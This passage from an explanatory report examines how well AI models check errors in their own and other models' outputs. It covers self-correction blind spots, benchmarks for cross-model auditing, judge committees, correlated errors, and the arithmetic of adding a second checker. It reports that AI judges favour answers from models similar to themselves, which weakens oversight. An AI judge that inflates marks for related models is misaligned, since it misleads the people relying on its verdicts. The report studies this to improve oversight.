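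Detecting errors helps little if the image generator is poor. A timeline of US presidents has to name 45 people. If a generator writes each name correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect timeline is 0.9⁴⁵, or about 0.9%, and eight attempts produce at least one perfect version only 7% of the time. A good checker would usually reject all eight. At 98% per name, a single attempt succeeds 40% of the time and at least one of eight succeeds 98% of the time, so a good checker is very useful for picking out a correct version. With the weaker generator, a user would do better to ask for the names as text and lay out the timeline with ordinary software.

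### Errors that models correct only in someone else's text

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models give themselves poor feedback unless someone tells them which answers are right. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, examined why. A model may leave its own error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to correct it or because it fails to use knowledge it has. To distinguish these causes, Tsui placed the same error, 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue, so that only the apparent source of the error differed.

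The study measures the gap with a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected when the error is the model's own ÷ share corrected when it is the user's)

A model that corrects 80% of the user's errors but only 28.4% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 64.5% (1 − 0.284 ÷ 0.80). The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that hadn't been trained to reason at length, on errors ranging from trivial sums to mistakes in long mathematical solutions. Claude Sonnet 4's was smaller, at 41.4%.

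Tsui traces the gap to training data. In ordinary collections of training conversations, the typical reply contains no correction words, such as "Wait" or "However". The typical reply contains 30 such words in one of the collections made with reasoning models and 170 in another. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models often had the knowledge they needed. But every test item contained an error, so the result doesn't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

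Tsui had also inserted most of these errors, rather than using ones the models had made. When models saw their own errors presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Copying an answer into a new chat and asking what is wrong with it is easy, but at these rates it would catch about one error in ten at best. The tests used only text and mostly older models. Assistants that reason before they answer have probably seen many more corrections in training, so their blind spot may be smaller.

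### Checking another model's reasoning

In a cross-audit, a model checks another model's output. *MMErroR* tests this with 1,997 short chains of reasoning about images, such as charts and biology diagrams. GPT-5 planted one error in each chain, and 20 experts checked an initial 10,000 examples. The tested model had to say which of four kinds of error the chain contained: misreading the image, applying wrong knowledge, misunderstanding the question or reasoning badly. In a harder version, it could also answer that there was no error. The figures show the percentage of chains for which the model named the right kind of error.

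| Model | Told that there is an error | Must also decide whether there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 66.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.3 | 58.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.0 | 55.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.2 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 59.3 | 50.4 |

Human experts scored between 76% and 90% on the easier version. The models' scores look better than they are, because a checker that always answered "wrong knowledge", without looking at anything, would be right for 44% of the errors and outscore three of the 12 models. Naming the kind of error is also less useful than saying what the error is. GPT-5.2 may have had an advantage on errors that its predecessor wrote.

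In a smaller experiment in the study, the researchers took 200 chains whose error each model had diagnosed correctly and 200 that it had misdiagnosed, then asked it the original questions about the images. The models answered far more of the questions correctly in the first group. A model is therefore less likely to catch another model's mistake on a question it would have got wrong itself. This is worrying for audits because those are the questions where a user needs the check.

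### Explaining an error and pointing to it

In *GAVEL*, Gao, Hashimoto and Saito (2026) asked models to explain what was wrong with a one-sentence description of an image and to draw a box around the part of the image that showed the mistake. The test has 5,606 sentences and 2,569 images, and the mistakes were made by eight captioning and image-generating models. GPT-5 graded the explanations, including its own, on a scale that the study converts to 0–100. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the human annotators' box, divided by the total area the two boxes covered, reached a threshold.

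| Model | Explanation, all sentences | Explanation, correct sentences | Box right, overlap 0.3 | Box right, overlap 0.5 | Box right, overlap 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70 | 58 | 34.1% | 17.4% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70 | 68 | 32.5% | 14.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 62 | 64 | 30.8% | 22.8% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54 | 74 | 15.1% | 12.1% | 9.1% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 52 | 76 | 23.5% | 15.8% | 9.4% |
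| InternVL3.5-8B | 44 | 82 | 17.3% | 10.3% | 6.0% |

A box of the right size passes the lowest threshold even if it is off by half its width, but GPT-5 met that threshold only a third of the time. A user who asks GPT-5 to mark the error will therefore often look in the wrong place, even if the explanation is good.

This doesn't prove that GPT-5 guessed its explanations, because giving coordinates seems to be partly a separate skill. When Gao and colleagues trained a small model on 35,000 similar examples, its success at the lowest threshold rose from 15.1% to 42.6%, but its explanation score rose only from 54 to 58.

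The models' ranking on correct sentences is almost the reverse of their overall ranking. InternVL3.5-8B was the worst at explaining errors and the best at leaving correct sentences alone, while GPT-5 was the opposite. Some of the difference between the models' scores may therefore reflect how readily they object rather than how well they tell correct sentences from incorrect ones.

### A committee of five judges

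If one checker is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to use several. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 27 teams built systems to find hallucinations, or claims that the image doesn't support, in AI models' answers about images. The systems had to mark the exact hallucinated words in English, French, Italian and Chinese.

*Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026) describes a committee of five judges built on four families of open models. Ehsan and colleagues trained four of the judges on different samples of annotated answers, to make their mistakes less alike, and gave the fifth judge six worked examples with each answer. The committee flags a passage if at least two judges mark it. It came first in French, Italian and Chinese and second in English on the two measures of correlation.

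The main score is the correlation between the committee's confidence in each character of text and the share of human annotators who marked it, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On the final test, the committee scored 0.53 in English, 0.59 in French, 0.56 in Italian and 0.61 in Chinese. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best single judge in every language, but only by between 0.02 and 0.04, and it took five times the work.

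When one vote was enough instead of two, the committee did worse than its best member in three of the four languages, because it accepted every judge's false alarms. Requiring three votes also lowered the scores on the final test. The team then added detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of its answers, but these didn't help overall because they made much the same errors as the judges.

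The study also gives the average number of annotators who marked text, grouped by how many judges flagged it. From these averages, about 45% of the annotators' marks fell on text that none of the five judges had flagged, and about 70% fell on text with fewer than the two votes needed. Some of the marks are debatable, because 80% to 86% of the marked text was marked by only one of the three annotators, and some annotators marked true statements that were hard to verify from the picture.

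All three tests check whether a text agrees with an image, not whether the image is correct. *MMErroR* and the competition treat the image as the truth. *GAVEL* includes some pictures generated from a sentence, so the error may be in the picture, but it still tests only whether the two match. If someone described the Rio slide with the sentence "Nigeria is a landlocked country in the Sahara", a perfect checker of this kind would approve it, because that is what the map shows.

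### When the judge reports a part that the generator left out

AI judges inspect images directly when researchers test image generators. In *VSF*, Guo and Du (2025) developed a method that makes a generator leave out an essential part of an object, such as the wheels of a bicycle. They used Llama 4 Maverick as the judge and asked it whether each picture showed the main object and whether the unwanted part was missing.

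To check the judge, Guo and Du labelled 80 pictures themselves. The judge agreed with them about the main object in 95% of cases and about the missing part in 85%. But the generators had left out the part in only 21 of the 80 pictures, so a judge that always answered "the part is still there" would have been right about the part 74% of the time. The study doesn't report the detailed counts, but if the comparison covered all 80 pictures, only one set of counts fits the published scores.

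| | Judge: part missing | Judge: part still there | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: part missing | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| People: part still there | 3 | 56 | 59 |

The judge wrongly reported the part as present in 9 of the 21 pictures where the generator had left it out. Its detection rate for missing parts was therefore 57%, although with so few pictures the true rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 76%. In a later missing-part study, which shares two researchers with this one, Guo and colleagues describe the judge's agreement with people as high and suggest that the missing parts were fairly obvious. Agreement was high mainly because most pictures still had the part, but the pictures without it matter most for judging the method.

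This kind of mistake makes a generator look worse than it is. If a user asked for a house without a roof and used the judge to decide whether to redraw the picture, the judge would reject many correct pictures. In other respects the judge's scores were too high, and it gave one completely distorted picture 70 out of 100 for quality.

Having the judge reason before answering raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy from 80% to 88% on a separate set of hand-labelled pictures, but lowered Llama's from 83% to 77%. A judge trained on similar pictures reached 90% on the same test. But a later model from the same project did poorly on the harder photographs in the missing-part study, so a judge's score on one kind of picture may not carry over to another.

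### Judges that favour models like themselves

Self-preference is the tendency of an AI judge to give its own answers higher marks than they deserve. Researchers often try to avoid it by using a different model as the judge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges also favour models that resemble them, so using a different model isn't enough.

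They had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models to questions from a set of 8,707 in 14 subjects. The judges had no answer key and relied on their own knowledge. The team measured the similarity of each judge and model from their answers to multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Simple agreement would be misleading here, since two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time are both right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

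similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account how likely each model was to choose each option.

Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of that correlation is justified, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. But after the team controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet Llama got 51% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

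A model used as a judge can favour the output of related models without recognising it as theirs. If it has learned the same error as the model it is checking, it will mark the false answer as correct. For example, a judge that has learned to place Mozambique on the west coast of Africa would approve a map that puts it there.

### How often models make the same mistake

Two checkers have correlated errors if they fail on the same items more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for a related pattern in two large collections of multiple-choice results. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer.

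| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if they chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed on their mistakes more often. But accurate models tended to share mistakes even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. The best available checkers may therefore add the least as second opinions on each other's work.

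Random choice is a low baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two people who had never met would also pick the same wrong option more than a third of the time. The high figures are evidence that the same wrong options mislead different models, but not necessarily that the models learned the same errors from each other or from the same texts.

When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. By contrast, if 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority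 would be right on more than 99% of questions.

The paper attributes the poor result to correlated errors. The weaker models must also have contributed, since they could outvote the best one. The committee in the hallucination competition may have avoided this because its judges were about equally good and two votes out of five were enough. Neither result shows how well voting would work on maps or slides that contain errors.

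### What a second checker adds

Suppose that two checkers each miss 20% of wrong images. If their misses are independent, both miss an image 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If their misses are correlated, the figure is higher. For two checkers with the same miss rate m and a correlation of r between their misses:

share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With r = 0.5, both checkers miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12% of wrong images. The first checker misses 20 of every 100 wrong images. An independent second checker would catch 16 of those 20, but the correlated one catches only 8.

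The second checker also raises false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 10% of correct images and a flag from either one counts, two independent checkers flag 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of correct images. If their false alarms are also correlated at 0.5, the rate is 14.5%, because they more often flag the same images. The alternative is to count an image as flagged only if both checkers flag it.

| Arrangement | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
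|---|---|---|
| One checker | 80% | 10% |
| Either may flag, independent | 96% | 19% |
| Either may flag, correlation 0.5 | 88% | 14.5% |
| Both must flag, independent | 64% | 1% |
| Both must flag, correlation 0.5 | 72% | 5.5% |

A user could get most of the improvement from 80% to 88% without a second checker. If a change in the prompt made the first checker object more often without changing its d′, and its false-alarm rate rose to 14.5%, it would detect about 86% of the errors. The correlated second checker adds only 2 points to that. By the same calculation, a single checker with a false-alarm rate of 19% would detect about 89% of the errors, so an independent second checker adds 7 points.

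Which arrangement is better depends on how much harm each mistake does. An office that can review many flags should let either checker raise one. If errors are rare and staff have little time, requiring both checkers to flag an error may be better, since most flags from a single checker would be false.

The correlation of 0.5 is only an example. The 60% from Kim and colleagues can't replace it, because that figure describes which wrong answer two models choose once both have failed, and the formula needs to know how often they fail together. A user can estimate it by giving both checkers the same images with planted errors. If each misses 6 of 30 and both miss the same 4, the joint rate is about 13.3%, and

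r = (0.133 − 0.04) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.58.

With only 30 images, this is a rough estimate, but it can reveal a second checker that adds almost nothing.

### When a second check is worth having

AI audits can be worthwhile even if the checkers make mistakes. To compare their settings, Guo and Du had Llama judge about 36,300 pictures (363 runs of 100 prompts each), far more than they could have labelled by hand. Annotators for *GAVEL* cost about 30 cents per pair of image and sentence, so at that rate, having people check as many pictures would have cost almost $11,000. A newsroom or ministry is unlikely to pay a person to check every slide, but it can have an AI check them all.

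Even a poor checker catches some errors that nobody would otherwise have looked for. Suppose a colleague catches 60% of the slides with errors and an AI checker catches 50%. If their misses are independent, together they catch 80%. But if the colleague stops checking because the AI has approved the slide, only 50% are caught, which is fewer than the colleague caught alone.

A second check helps most when it draws on something the first lacked. Another model can have different strengths, although accurate models share many mistakes. On scientific papers, GPT-4.1 was better at finding manipulated images and o3 was better at finding mistakes in equations, so using both makes sense for a paper with photographs and proofs. Pairing two versions of the same company's model is less promising.

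An outside reference, such as a trusted map or a database of borders, can correct an error that all the models share. For a generated picture, the user's request is also a reference. Guo and Du had another model write the image prompt and the judge's two questions together, so the judge was told exactly which part should be missing. A reference helps only if the checker uses it, and models sometimes discount even a correct report from an object detector.

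A narrow question leaves the model less to work out. On *MMErroR*, every model did better when it was told that there was an error and only had to name the kind. A person can also verify the answer to "Which country does this line end at?", while "Is this map correct?" produces only a verdict. A second checker shouldn't see the first one's conclusion, since models often follow hints.

Asking a model the same question again mostly repeats its first judgement, as happened with GPT-6.1 and the crowded scenes. Asking "Are you sure?" is no better as a check, because it adds no information about the picture and may only signal that the user wants a different answer. When GPT-5 couldn't write "North Dakota" on a map, asking it to try again gave it another chance, but comparing the map with a list of states would at least have shown the user which names were wrong.
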